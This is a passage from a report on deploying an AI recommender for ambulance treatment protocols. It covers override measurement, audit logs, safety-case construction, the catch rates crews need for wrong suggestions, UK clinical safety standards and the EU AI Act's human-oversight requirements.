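| Before the crew chooses | 300 seconds | Mostly during the journey | The crew may look for signs that fit the suggestion |
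| After the crew chooses | 800 seconds | At the patient's side on every call | It comes too late to help the crew prepare |
| Only on disagreement | 300 seconds | At the patient's side on 30 calls | It interrupts care, and a crew may take a blank screen for agreement |

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear evidence that radiologists took longer when they answered before seeing the software's opinion. Their median was 152 seconds per X-ray, compared with 139 for radiologists who saw the opinion from the start. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference of a minute in either direction, which would matter far more in an ambulance.

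It seems best to combine a suggestion shown on the way to the patient with a warning at the patient's side. Ideally, the two crew members see the suggestion after telling each other what they expect from the dispatch notes. The warning appears only if the crew's choice and the suggestion are a pair that the medical director has marked as dangerous to confuse. If that happens on five calls in 100, the total time is about 350 seconds. The warning should be one line that needs no tap, because Hou and colleagues recommend that software show no prompts requiring evaluation during the most serious emergencies. A wrong protocol can also do the most harm on those calls, so a service should test even this short warning in simulations.

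### The caller's words beside the suggestion

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 clinicians, 19 of whom had come to expect information to change between the caller and the crew. One said that New York dispatchers use "injury major" for anything from a toe injury to an amputation, and that calls for abdominal pain had turned out to be cardiac arrests. Another described a call for an unresponsive patient, followed seconds later by a note mentioning seizures.

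A recommender adds another step where information can be lost. A crew that sees only "Cardiac chest pain, 0.70" can't tell whether the caller described crushing pain or pain that came on with a cough. To judge the suggestion, the crew needs to see the caller's description on the same screen.

The screen should also separate information the software used from information that arrived later. Suppose the man's wife adds at 14:05 that he fell off a ladder that morning. The display could read: "14:03: chest pain, sweating. Added 14:05, not used in this suggestion: fell off a ladder this morning." The crew can then see at once why the suggestion might be wrong. The typed line is the call-taker's summary, so the crew should still ask the wife what happened.

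### What ambulance clinicians fear

Hou and colleagues interviewed 16 emergency medical technicians and nine paramedics in June and July 2025. The counts show how many of them raised each concern about imagined AI tools, not how common each concern is in the profession.

Accuracy came up most often (19 of 25), and seven people worried about lost connections and system failures. One predicted that a crew would never take the tool out again if it lost its connection in the field. The protocol list should therefore work offline, so that a crew can still reject a suggestion or work without one.

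Eleven feared losing their autonomy. One paramedic said that AI would take the thinking out of the job and leave "bodies that move other bodies around". Nine said that clinicians, especially new ones, could rely too much on the software and let their skills fade. An override that takes no extra taps protects a crew's right to decide, but it doesn't keep the crew in practice. Hou and colleagues suggest giving more guidance in training and on less serious calls, and reducing it as clinicians gain experience.

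Nine people worried about liability. One pointed out that a clinician who followed the software to the wrong protocol would still be the one held liable. Two feared that managers would use AI to monitor them or to scrutinize decisions they had made under extreme time pressure.

The researchers also stress shared awareness, meaning that everyone on a team has the same understanding of what they need to coordinate. Crews often talk little while they work, so if the paramedic rejects the cardiac protocol on her tablet and her partner's screen still shows it, he may keep preparing for a heart attack. Both screens should change together, and she should also tell him.

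### Two crews with the same override rate

The number of overrides is a poor measure of crews or the software, because crews that differ widely in judgment can override equally often. In an invented example, two crews each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 270 are wrong, about the same share as in the TeleEMS test on primary symptoms. Crew A rejects 85% of the wrong suggestions and 5% of the right ones, while Crew B rejects 50% of the wrong ones and 18% of the right ones. Both crews override about 266 suggestions.

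| Outcome | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion, accepted | 694 | 599 |
| Right suggestion, rejected | 36 | 131 |
| Wrong suggestion, rejected | 230 | 135 |
| Wrong suggestion, accepted | 40 | 135 |
| **Total overrides** | **266** | **266** |

Both crews have an override rate of about 27%, but Crew B accepts more than three times as many wrong suggestions. About 86% of Crew A's overrides are justified, compared with 51% of Crew B's.

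The override rate mixes two quantities that the service needs to know separately:

override rate = (share of suggestions that are wrong × share of those rejected) + (share that are right × share of those rejected).

Many combinations of justified and unjustified overrides give the same total. With 270 wrong suggestions and 266 overrides, a crew could have accepted as few as four wrong suggestions if every override was justified, or all 270 if none was.

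A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, and by the second year only 12%. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none, and their override rates alone cannot show which of them were right.

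### Filling in the four outcomes

To complete the table for real calls, reviewers have to decide whether each suggestion was right. They can't use the protocol the crew recorded, because a crew that accepts a suggestion records the suggested protocol and a crew that overrides it records a different one. Every accepted suggestion would therefore count as right and every overridden one as wrong.

The crew's own assessment can't show whether the crew was right, although Torlén Wennlund and colleagues used it as the standard for judging call-takers. The review therefore needs other evidence, such as the examination findings, the ECG, the patient's response to treatment and the hospital diagnosis.

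In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed 382 medication alerts from a Seoul emergency department in this way. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse judged whether each alert was relevant to the patient and whether the physician who received it had responded appropriately.

The physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified. The reviewers judged 92.4% of all responses appropriate, but that figure is too reassuring, because only 28 alerts were relevant and the physicians overrode 15 of them, more than half. Park and colleagues had selected 20 frequently overridden types of alert, so these rates do not describe the whole hospital.

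The computer log in the same study undercounted overrides, classing 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden, compared with 355 after the review. Many physicians had cancelled an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again, which the reviewers counted as an override if it happened within 48 hours. A recommender's log could be wrong in a similar way if it recorded the first protocol a crew opened as the crew's decision. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* uses a stricter definition, counting a response to an alert only if a clinical action followed, such as placing an order. For a crew, the equivalent would be the protocol it finally recorded and the treatments it gave.

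Reviewers also need to examine accepted suggestions. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*, note that most studies have evaluated only overrides, which can't reveal wrong suggestions that clinicians accepted. In the invented example, a random sample of 100 acceptances would contain about five or six wrong suggestions for Crew A and 18 for Crew B. Multiplying each crew's error rate by its 734 acceptances would estimate how many wrong suggestions it accepted in total.

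Reviewers who see the suggestion first may be swayed by it, just as a crew may. They should read the case without it and write down the protocol they think was right given what the crew knew, before comparing their choice with the suggestion. A separate column can show what the patient turned out to need.

Even careful reviewers disagree, as Park and colleagues found when they measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 for the relevance of the alerts and only 0.28 for the physicians' responses, although it tends to be low when nearly all cases fall into one category. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reviewed 300 overrides against set criteria and reported a kappa of 0.93. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. Its reviewers did not know how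 often each clinician overrode alerts, so a clinician's reputation for ignoring alerts was less likely to affect their judgments.

Later tests can help, but they need interpretation. When radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, radiologist and software both found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

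### The minimum log

A reviewer can reconstruct a decision only if the software saved what the crew saw. The table shows an invented entry for the man with chest pain, from the version of his case where the paramedic suspected a muscular cause but stayed with the cardiac protocol.

| Item | Example | Use in review |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 58, male, chest pain, "chest pain, sweating", as entered at 14:03 | Separates bad information from a bad prediction |
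| Versions | Recommender 2.1, and the protocols of 1 August 2026 | Links errors to an update |
| Scores | Cardiac 0.70, general medical 0.19, breathing difficulty 0.09, anything else 0.02 | Allows a check of calibration and cut-offs |
| Display | Cardiac protocol only, on the vehicle terminal, opened at 14:06 | Shows whether the crew could have seen it |
| Decision | Cardiac protocol recorded, no drugs given | Identifies an acceptance or an override |
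| Reason | "Pain on pressing, kept to cardiac protocol to be safe" | Explains the choice |
| Times | Suggestion 14:03, arrival 14:12, protocol opened 14:19 | Shows what the crew knew when it chose |
| Later findings | Blood pressure 110, ECG, clot in the lung found at hospital | Helps reviewers judge the suggestion |

Accepting the recommendation was reasonable given what the paramedic knew, although the man turned out to need care for a clot. If the log saved only "accepted", a reviewer could not separate what the paramedic knew at the time from what was learned later.

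The display entry shows whether the crew opened the suggestion. A crew that didn't open it can't have accepted or rejected it, even if its choice happens to match the software's, so the service should count such calls separately. The log should also include calls on which the software abstained or failed. Even a full log can't show whether a crew would have chosen the same protocol without the suggestion. To find out, the service could ask crews on a small random sample of less serious calls to make a provisional choice before they see the suggestion.

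A case review by the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch (2025) shows how useful a record of individual steps can be. A call-taker told someone calling about a patient in respiratory distress that help would take about an hour, and gave few further instructions. The software's log showed that the call-taker had ended the call with the "Urgent Disconnect" option, but not why. The reviewer thought the use of this option probably explained the missing instructions.

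### Reason codes and the fear of blame

A short list of reasons would be enough for most overrides: the patient's condition differs from the one reported in the call, the call details were wrong or out of date, the treatment is unsuitable or already given, the suggestion came too late, or something else. These reasons need different responses. Wrong call details may mean that the call-taker's questions should change, while unsuitable treatments may mean that a hard rule is missing. A condition that looks different on examination may need no change, since the software did not have that information.

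A stated reason does not prove that an override was justified, because a tired paramedic may tap the first item on the list every time. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, treat the reasons clinicians give and the appropriateness of their overrides as separate questions, and a service should do the same. Reviewers can often judge an override without a stated reason. The Seoul system did not collect reasons, yet Park and colleagues could judge the physician's response in all but six of the 382 cases.

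The main objection to asking crews for a reason when they override a suggestion is that it discourages overrides. If accepting takes one tap and rejecting takes one tap plus an explanation, a busy crew has an incentive to accept. Direct tests of this effect are hard to find, but the objection is plausible, and a service can design around it. The crew should give the reason after the call, while writing its report, and the software should ask about a random sample of acceptances too. Asking about acceptances can reveal that a crew followed a suggestion without noticing relevant information, such as the note about the ladder. To measure any remaining effect, the service could ask for reasons on a random half of calls and compare how many wrong suggestions crews accept in each half.

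Moving the question to the end of the call won't remove the fear of blame. If a patient dies after a paramedic rejected a suggestion that proved right, the log will make her decision look worse than it would have without the software. If she accepted a wrong suggestion, she may still be responsible. A cautious paramedic could decide that following the software is easier to defend, even when her examination suggests otherwise.

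The medical director can reduce that pressure by issuing a written rule before launch that reviews will judge a crew on its examination and the written protocol, whether or not the crew agreed with the software. Hou and colleagues recommend complete audit trails, used for learning and not surveillance, but also want clinicians to control how their data are shared. A service can't fully satisfy both, because a log is useless for finding errors if people can remove awkward calls from it. The service could keep every call but hide names from reviewers, report results for groups of crews, and publish a separate procedure for suspected misconduct.

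It should not promise that the records will stay private. The International Academies' case review, including details from the software's log, appeared on the UK judiciary's website.

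## The safety case for keeping paramedics in the loop

A paramedic can override any suggestion, but the medical director still has to decide whether that makes the recommender safe enough to use. The director can use a safety case to make that decision and record the reasons for it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a recommender, the argument depends heavily on keeping the paramedic "in the loop", which here means that no treatment starts until she has examined the patient and chosen a protocol.

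### What a safety case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "crews notice when the software stops working". The evidence for that claim might be a test in which engineers cut the connection and watched what crews did. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example why a result from a parked ambulance should also hold in a moving one. Some arguments are comparative, intended to show only that a new system is no worse than what people use now.

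*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and rail industries followed after their own major accidents. Under this approach, regulators set goals and operators explain how they meet them, because fixed technical rules can fall behind a fast-changing technology.

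Habli and colleagues acknowledge that robust evidence for the effectiveness of safety cases is lacking, and that industries have adopted them mainly because the idea seems sensible. Safety cases can also become a mere paperwork exercise, a danger highlighted in the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in 2006. In *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli (2022) suggest the more modest aim of making a system's risks explicit. Even that would help a medical director, because a written case makes it easy to see which claims lack evidence.

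### A safety case for the recommender

Suppose a New York ambulance service wants to use the recommender that suggested the cardiac protocol for the 58-year-old man with chest pain. The top claim of its safety case could be that crews who see a suggested protocol on the way to a patient cause no more harm than crews who do not, provided that a paramedic examines the patient and chooses the protocol before treatment starts.

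The safety claim applies only in the intended setting: one service, one version of the software, the protocols of 1 August 2026 and ambulances with a paramedic on board. Habli and colleagues also ask for an argument that the system stays safe outside that setting. The simplest argument is that the recommender makes no suggestions there. If a crew has no paramedic, or the call involves several patients, the screen reads "No suggestion".

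The next step is to list the hazards, meaning the ways in which the system could contribute to harm.

| Hazard | How it could affect the man with chest pain | Main safeguard | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crew accepts a wrong order | His blood pressure is 110, and a crew expecting a heart attack gives nitroglycerin anyway | The paramedic checks each drug's conditions | How many wrong suggestions crews catch in simulations |
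| The crew delays a right order | The screen suggests the general medical protocol, and the crew leaves the ECG until later | Crews can open any protocol without dealing with the suggestion | Time to the first ECG with and without suggestions |
| The crew fixes on the first suggestion | The crew keeps treating his heart after learning that he fell off a ladder | The suggestion shrinks to one line when the crew arrives | How often crews change protocol after a contradictory finding |
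| The software fails silently | The screen still shows the suggestion for the previous patient | Each suggestion carries an incident number and a time | Tests with lost connections, empty fields and old data |
| Some callers get worse service | His wife speaks little English, and the call-taker can type only "sick" | The software prompts the call-taker to bring in an interpreter | Errors and abstentions by language and type of caller |

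The last hazard has already appeared in a related system, Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alert software. Zicari presented an assessment of it that outside experts carried out jointly with the emergency service. Participants in one workshop reported that the software missed more arrests when the caller was away from the patient, did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect.

Silent failure is difficult to detect because the screen looks normal. Aircraft designers sometimes add a monitor that switches to a simpler system when performance drops, but Habli and colleagues point out that software often cannot check in real time whether an AI classifier is right. A monitor in an ambulance could detect an old timestamp or an empty age field, but not that the cardiac protocol is wrong for the patient.

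Each hazard should lead to a testable requirement. In Habli and colleagues' wildfire detection example, a satellite system has to identify 95% of active fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. If crews without suggestions choose the wrong protocol on 5% of calls, an equivalent requirement for the recommender could be that crews with suggestions do so on no more than 5%.

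The requirements then become supporting claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence in 2026 | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Crews choose the wrong protocol no more often with suggestions than without | Tests of software alone, and call centre trials of other tasks | How many wrong suggestions crews would catch |
| Suggestions do not delay treatment | The design has no confirmation step | How long crews spend reading and discussing them |
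| Crews notice when the software fails | The service can test this before launch | Faults that nobody thought to test |
| No group of patients does worse | The service can check its own past calls | Small groups may take years to measure |

Removing doubt about the first claim would take a lot of doctors' time. To rule out a rise of one percentage point in a 5% error rate, with the usual statistical settings, a service would need about 7,400 calls with suggestions and the same number without. If two doctors each spent five minutes per call deciding which protocol was right, the review would take them about 2,500 hours in total. A margin of two points would reduce that to about 620 hours, but the study could then miss a 40% increase in crews' mistakes.

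### Why the paramedic's check counts

By examining the patient, the paramedic gets evidence that was not in the call record the recommender used. A second program working from the same record could not obtain that evidence, however accurate the program was.

The paramedic can also stop the treatment. She can measure the patient's blood pressure again before each dose of nitroglycerin and give no more if the pressure has fallen. She has the most control before the first dose, because she can't undo a dose he has already taken. The check therefore has to come before treatment, even if someone reviews the case afterwards.

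The paramedic is accountable for her actions, which gives her a reason to check carefully. But fear of blame can also lead people to defer to the software, a concern that the Copenhagen assessment raises about dispatchers. The safety case should therefore include the medical director's written rule for judging crews in reviews.

These are good reasons to think that a paramedic can catch wrong suggestions, but the safety case also needs to establish how many she must catch.

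### How many wrong suggestions crews must catch

Let w be the share of calls on which the suggestion is wrong, and u the share on which crews without suggestions choose the wrong protocol. Let c be the share of wrong suggestions that crews catch, meaning that they choose the right protocol instead.

If crews accept every right suggestion, they end up with the wrong protocol on w × (1 − c) of calls. They do no worse than unaided crews when w × (1 − c) is no larger than u, which rearranges to

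c ≥ 1 − u ÷ w.

In the TeleEMS test on primary symptoms, the top suggestion differed from the crew's recorded protocol in 27% of cases, so w is 0.27. If u is 0.05, a value invented for illustration, crews must catch at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.27, or about 81%, of the wrong suggestions. In 1,000 calls, that means catching 220 of 270 to end up with the same 50 mistakes as unaided crews.

The result depends heavily on the software's accuracy. If w were 0.10, crews would need to catch only half of the wrong suggestions. In the Swedish trial of ambulance assignment, the software was wrong less often than unaided staff, so it could have helped even if staff had caught none of its errors.

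The formula leaves out right suggestions that crews wrongly reject. If crews reject a share r of them, the condition becomes

c ≥ 1 − [u − (1 − w) × r] ÷ w.

| Right suggestions that crews reject | Wrong suggestions they must catch |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 5% | 95% |
| 7% | Even 100% is not enough |

The 5% row describes a crew that ignores the screen and makes its usual mistakes whether the suggestion is right or wrong. This crew in effect catches 95% of wrong suggestions and rejects 5% of right ones, so it does no better or worse than it would without the recommender. The recommender helps only if it prevents more mistakes when it is right than it causes when it is wrong. The 81% requirement is therefore the most lenient possible, and it applies only if right suggestions prevent every mistake the crew would otherwise have made on those calls.

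Crew A from the override example caught 85% of wrong suggestions, which passes the simple test, but it also rejected 5% of right ones. It made 76 mistakes in 1,000 calls, compared with 50 for the invented unaided crews, so it would have done better without the software.

The two error rates also need to use the same definition of "wrong". The 27% counts disagreements with the crew's recorded protocol, and by that standard unaided crews are never wrong. If they are actually wrong on 5% of calls, the recommender's true error rate could be between 22% and 32%, depending on how often it disagreed with a crew that was mistaken. Crews would then have to catch between 77% and 84% of its errors.

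Treating all mistakes as equally harmful is another simplification. In the invented confusion table, 5.4% of suggestions were dangerously wrong. If unaided crews make dangerous mistakes on 0.5% of calls, crews using the system must catch about 91% of its dangerous suggestions to do no worse. A medical director should therefore do this calculation separately for dangerous mistakes.

Hiding low-scoring suggestions lowers w, but it may not make the requirement easier to meet, because the remaining calls are probably easier for crews as well. If the suggestions still shown are wrong 16% of the time and unaided crews are wrong on 2% of those calls, crews must catch 87.5% of the wrong suggestions. The formula also does not count the time a crew saves by preparing early.

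### When the same call misleads both

The recommender and the crew can make the same mistake because both start from what the caller said. If a patient is having a heart attack but the caller insists it is a stomach bug, the call-taker may file the call under abdominal pain. The crew then receives that category, a short report and a suggested protocol, which look like three separate pieces of evidence for a stomach problem even though they all come from one mistaken caller.

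Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 calls are misleading, and that the recommender is wrong on 90 of them and on 180 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is 27%. Crews catch 90% of the wrong suggestions on ordinary calls but only half on misleading ones, because the same call information has misled them too.

| Type of call | Wrong suggestions | Caught by the crew | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
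| Ordinary | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Misleading | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 270 | 207 (77%) | 63 |

In a simulation that used only ordinary calls, crews would catch 90% of wrong suggestions, above the required 81%. In service, they would catch only 77%. The simulation must therefore include callers who name the wrong illness, give contradictory answers or cannot see the patient.

In Copenhagen, the software and the call-takers seem to have missed many of the same cardiac arrests. Paramedics should do better because they can examine the patient, but the call can influence which examinations they choose. A crew that expects a stomach bug may not record an ECG.

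A crew can make its check more independent by asking the patient or family again what happened, and by taking a basic set of measurements whatever the screen suggests. The partner who has not been reading the terminal could also give an opinion first. These steps don't remove the problem entirely, because a careful crew could still reasonably have chosen the cardiac protocol for the man with a clot in his lung.

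### A check in name only

Critics of human oversight argue that it is often only nominal. A paramedic treating a very sick patient in a noisy room, with a frightened family present, may follow the software's suggestion because she has no time to think of an alternative. Sujan and colleagues list uncritical reliance and fading skills among the risks, as ambulance clinicians did in their interviews. Habli and colleagues add that people cannot oversee software properly if they don't know how it reached its answer, or if they work in an organisation where disagreeing with it feels unsafe.

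This objection is convincing if the crew checks the recommendation only by tapping "confirm". It is weaker if the check is the examination the crew would carry out anyway. The New York protocols already place that examination before treatment under a specific protocol, and the recommender does not shorten it.

The service should measure how well paramedics catch the software's mistakes under realistic pressure. It could give crews wrong suggestions in simulations with noise, interruptions and a deteriorating patient, and count how many they catch. If they catch too few, the medical director should remove from the safety case the claim that paramedics will correct the software. The service could then limit suggestions to equipment the crew should bring, or stop showing suggestions.

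The reply is weakest for the sickest patients, because crews may have to treat them before fully examining them. On those calls, it would be safer to remove the suggestion when the crew arrives and let them work from the written protocol.

### A check that delays treatment

The opposite objection is that a compulsory check takes time. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care, where nurses officially needed a written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, a patient may need the drug immediately, or a busy doctor may approve it verbally and write the prescription later. Software that required an electronic prescription first would prevent this sensible adjustment.

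A similar rule could do serious harm in an ambulance. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that each minute of delay to defibrillation reduces the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest by 10%. At that rate, a 15-second confirmation would reduce it by about 2.5%, and a frozen screen could reduce it much further.

The paramedic should make the treatment decision, but she should not have to enter it into the software before acting. The standing order authorizes her to treat, so she can start when the order's conditions are met and record the protocol later. Only the software's own actions, such as adding an entry to the patient's chart, should wait for her approval.

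Skipping the check that a patient meets the conditions for a drug would save seconds, but some patients would get the wrong drug. Preparing drugs on the way to the patient can recover part of that time more safely.

Both replies rest mainly on reasoning. It is hard to find studies that measure how often a paramedic's check is only a formality, or how long a confirmation step delays treatment.

### Applying York's BIG argument

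The case so far concerns crews and equipment. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, propose a wider template, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. A balanced case weighs safety against other ethical aims, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects its ethical, organisational and technical parts. A grounded case keeps to established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

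The ethical part covers who benefits and who bears the risk. The template rules out arrangements in which a group takes on risk and gets no benefit. That could happen to patients whose callers speak little English, if the recommender usually abstains for them and is often wrong when it does make a recommendation. A service can detect the problem only by recording callers' languages, which reduces their privacy. The safety case should state that trade-off and justify it.

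The arrangement is also unfair to paramedics if the software mostly suggests what they already know, but its log exposes them to blame whenever they disagree with it.

The system part covers the ambulance, the crew and the hazards, and its requirements determine how accurate the model has to be. Suppose simulations show that crews catch 75% of wrong suggestions and reject 1% of right ones, and the service will accept the wrong protocol on no more than 5% of calls. Then

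0.25 × w + 0.01 × (1 − w) ≤ 0.05,

so w can be at most 0.167. The top suggestion must be right on at least 83% of calls, compared with 73% in the TeleEMS test on primary symptoms. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore hard to judge without knowing how well local crews correct mistakes.

A service that used a commercial language model would need the separate part of the BIG argument that covers general-purpose models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the supplier may update such a model outside the control of the organisation using it. Tests on the old version would then be poor evidence about the new one, even if the screen looked the same.

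The template helps a service find gaps but does not fill them. Habli and colleagues admit that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into specific requirements. A service would still have to decide how large a difference between English-speaking and other callers it would accept.

### The Welsh ASSIST project

The closest real attempt at such a safety case was ASSIST, a project on cardiac arrest alerts for call-takers in Wales, though it did not involve choosing treatment protocols. LifeStories Magazine's *Using AI to reduce risks of out-of-hospital cardiac arrests in Wales* (2022) dates its launch to December 2020. The project aimed to adapt software from the Danish company Corti, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service. The Health Research Authority's *ASSIST* record lists open questions, including how the organisation would decide whether the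 tool was safe to use.

The Danish results could not settle that question for Wales. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023) explain in *Information governance as a socio-technical process* that much of Wales is rural, with long journeys to patients, while the earlier studies covered densely populated areas. The software would also have to work in Welsh English and Welsh. Sujan and colleagues warned that there might be too few cardiac arrest calls in Welsh to train it, and wanted the developer to provide evidence that the software could handle them.

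The plan was to interview 15 to 20 staff, including call-takers, paramedics and managers, about working practices, training, trust and how to investigate incidents. The team would then build the safety case in three steps:

1. Identify the hazards and the safety requirements for the whole clinical system.
2. Turn these into requirements for the AI model and its screen.
3. Test the system in a simulation, measuring the time to recognise an arrest, the time to act, the user's experience and the workload.

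The software would not run on live calls, and the call-taker would still make the final decision. Three of the seven people who wrote the plan declared that they worked for Corti.

The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* page reports that the team interviewed staff, defined the software's operating conditions, set safety requirements and started the safety case. Preston, Sujan and Habli list ASSIST among completed demonstration projects, but a finished safety case and the interview results are hard to find in print, so it is unclear what staff thought of the alerts or whether the simulation took place.

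The main published finding is that call data was hard to access. Rees and colleagues write that the team spent most of the two-year project learning the rules and negotiating how to share call recordings, with talks lasting more than 18 months. The team could not make the recordings fully anonymous, because a voice can identify a person. Asking callers for consent could have distressed people who had just been through an emergency. Patients' implied consent covers their direct care, which did not seem to include safety testing. Regulators discussed the problem informally but gave no formal advice.

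One solution was to install the software on the ambulance service's own computers, so that the recordings would stay there. Corti had doubts about running a separate local copy. Rees and colleagues also saw a risk that this would shift responsibility for proving safety from the developer to the ambulance service, although neither had experience of building a safety case. A recommender that reads typed call data would avoid recognisable voices, but names and addresses in the text could still identify patients.

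The software had not entered service in Wales when the University of York published its *More than research* page. The page is undated but was online by July 2024, so the software may have launched since. The page reasonably describes the partnerships and the lessons about data sharing as successes, but these are not evidence that the alerts were safe.

According to Zicari, Copenhagen's emergency service put the alerts into use in autumn 2020, a few months before publication of the trial that found no clear improvement in recognition of cardiac arrest. The assessors found no justification for the chosen balance between missed arrests and false alarms, and dispatchers had not helped design the system. It was also unclear whether dispatchers should defer to the alerts or had to justify ignoring them. A safety case written before launch would have exposed these gaps.

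### The UK clinical safety standards

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the health and care organisations that deploy them. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues) explains that a manufacturer can reuse one DCB0129 safety case for every customer, but each customer needs its own DCB0160 assessment. Clinical safety officers, who are clinicians trained in digital safety, must carry out the assessments.

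The vendor's safety case for the recommender would cover training data, calibration, software faults and updates. The ambulance service's case would cover its own protocols, crews, callers and vehicle terminals. It should also include the number of wrong suggestions that crews catch, because that depends on local training and working conditions. A New York service does not have to follow either standard, but could usefully divide the work in the same way.

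The current versions, DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, date from 2018 and are under review. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of newer technologies, including AI. The public consultation closes on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

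NHS England states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions of the two standards, which means taking them into account. This is weaker than the legal requirement to comply that Oskrochi and colleagues describe, although NHS guidance does tell organisations not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 created a stronger duty to comply with information standards, which can also apply to IT providers. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

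Many organisations have no documented safety case. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Among the technologies with data, 17.3% had documents for both standards and 70.1% had none. At the eight ambulance trusts that provided enough data, the median share of technologies with documents for both was 26.4%, ranging from 0% to 92.3% across trusts. Without these documents, an organisation cannot show why it considered a product safe, although the product is not necessarily dangerous.

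Researchers quoted by BMJ Group (2026) want products to be assessed centrally and risks managed locally, with stronger enforcement. Central assessment could spare each ambulance service from examining the same model. Each service would still have to test whether its own paramedics catch 81% of wrong suggestions, because central assessment could not establish that.

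## Authorising, testing and monitoring the system

A medical director who accepts the safety case still has to authorise the recommender. That authorisation lets crews see its suggestions, but their permission to treat comes from the standing order, which applies to the 58-year-old man with chest pain whether the screen shows the cardiac protocol, the wrong protocol or nothing.

### What the medical director approves

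A suggestion predicts which protocol a crew will record, so it can't expand what the crew may do or justify a departure from the protocol. A New York paramedic still needs a physician's agreement for a fourth dose of epinephrine, even if the allergic reaction protocol scores 0.99.

The director's written approval should cover:

- the protocols that the software may suggest, under their current names
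- the cut-offs, the hard rules and the pairs of protocols that are dangerous to confuse
- the crews and screens that will receive suggestions
- the exact versions of the software and the treatment protocols
- the events that will lead the service to switch the software off, and who may do so at three in the morning
- the date on which the approval lapses.

Time-limited approval has a precedent in drug shortages. When a service has to substitute one medicine for another, the Massachusetts Department of Public Health requires approval from the medical director and the pharmacy director of the service's affiliated hospital, and the approval must have an expiry date. If approval for the recommender expired after six months, the medical director would have to look at the monitoring results before renewing it.

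A local director may not have clear authority to approve the software alone. The Massachusetts protocols have a section of "medical director options", such as ultrasound devices for paramedics, but the section's contents list has no entry for recommendation software. The state may see no need for one, because a suggestion is not a medical procedure, but a service should get the state's answer in writing before launch.

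### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose (European Union, 2024). Point 5(d) of Annex III classes systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons" as high-risk. It also covers systems that dispatch emergency services, set priorities for dispatch or triage emergency patients.

A recommender probably counts as classifying calls, because it sorts each one under a treatment protocol. There is some doubt, since the high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) mostly concern urgency, dispatch or triage, and a suggestion that only the crew sees affects none of these. But one similar example is software that listens to a call, compares it with past calls and helps the call-taker judge its severity. The Commission counts this software as high-risk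 even though it only assists the call-taker.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords falls outside point 5(d). A tool that shows responders where casualties are, without evaluating them, falls inside it but qualifies for an exception. According to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, the exception covers systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", including by not materially influencing decisions. A vendor could hardly claim this exception for the recommender while selling it as a way to change what crews prepare. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, and a final version is hard to find.

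The high-risk duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the amendments of July 2026 postponed these duties without changing their substance. Software that recommends treatment for an individual patient may also be a medical device. If so, it could be high-risk under the Act's product rules, which apply from 2 August 2028.

The duties apply to systems in service before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes the timetable for public authorities as unclear. Many ambulance services are public bodies, and a recommender needs regular updates, so a service should plan for the 2027 date.

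One of these duties, in Article 14, is human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while using it. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

The override described earlier would meet much of Article 14, but the article sets no minimum share of wrong suggestions that people must catch. A system could therefore comply even if people caught fewer than the 81% required in the safety case's worked example.

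### The FDA's guidance on decision support

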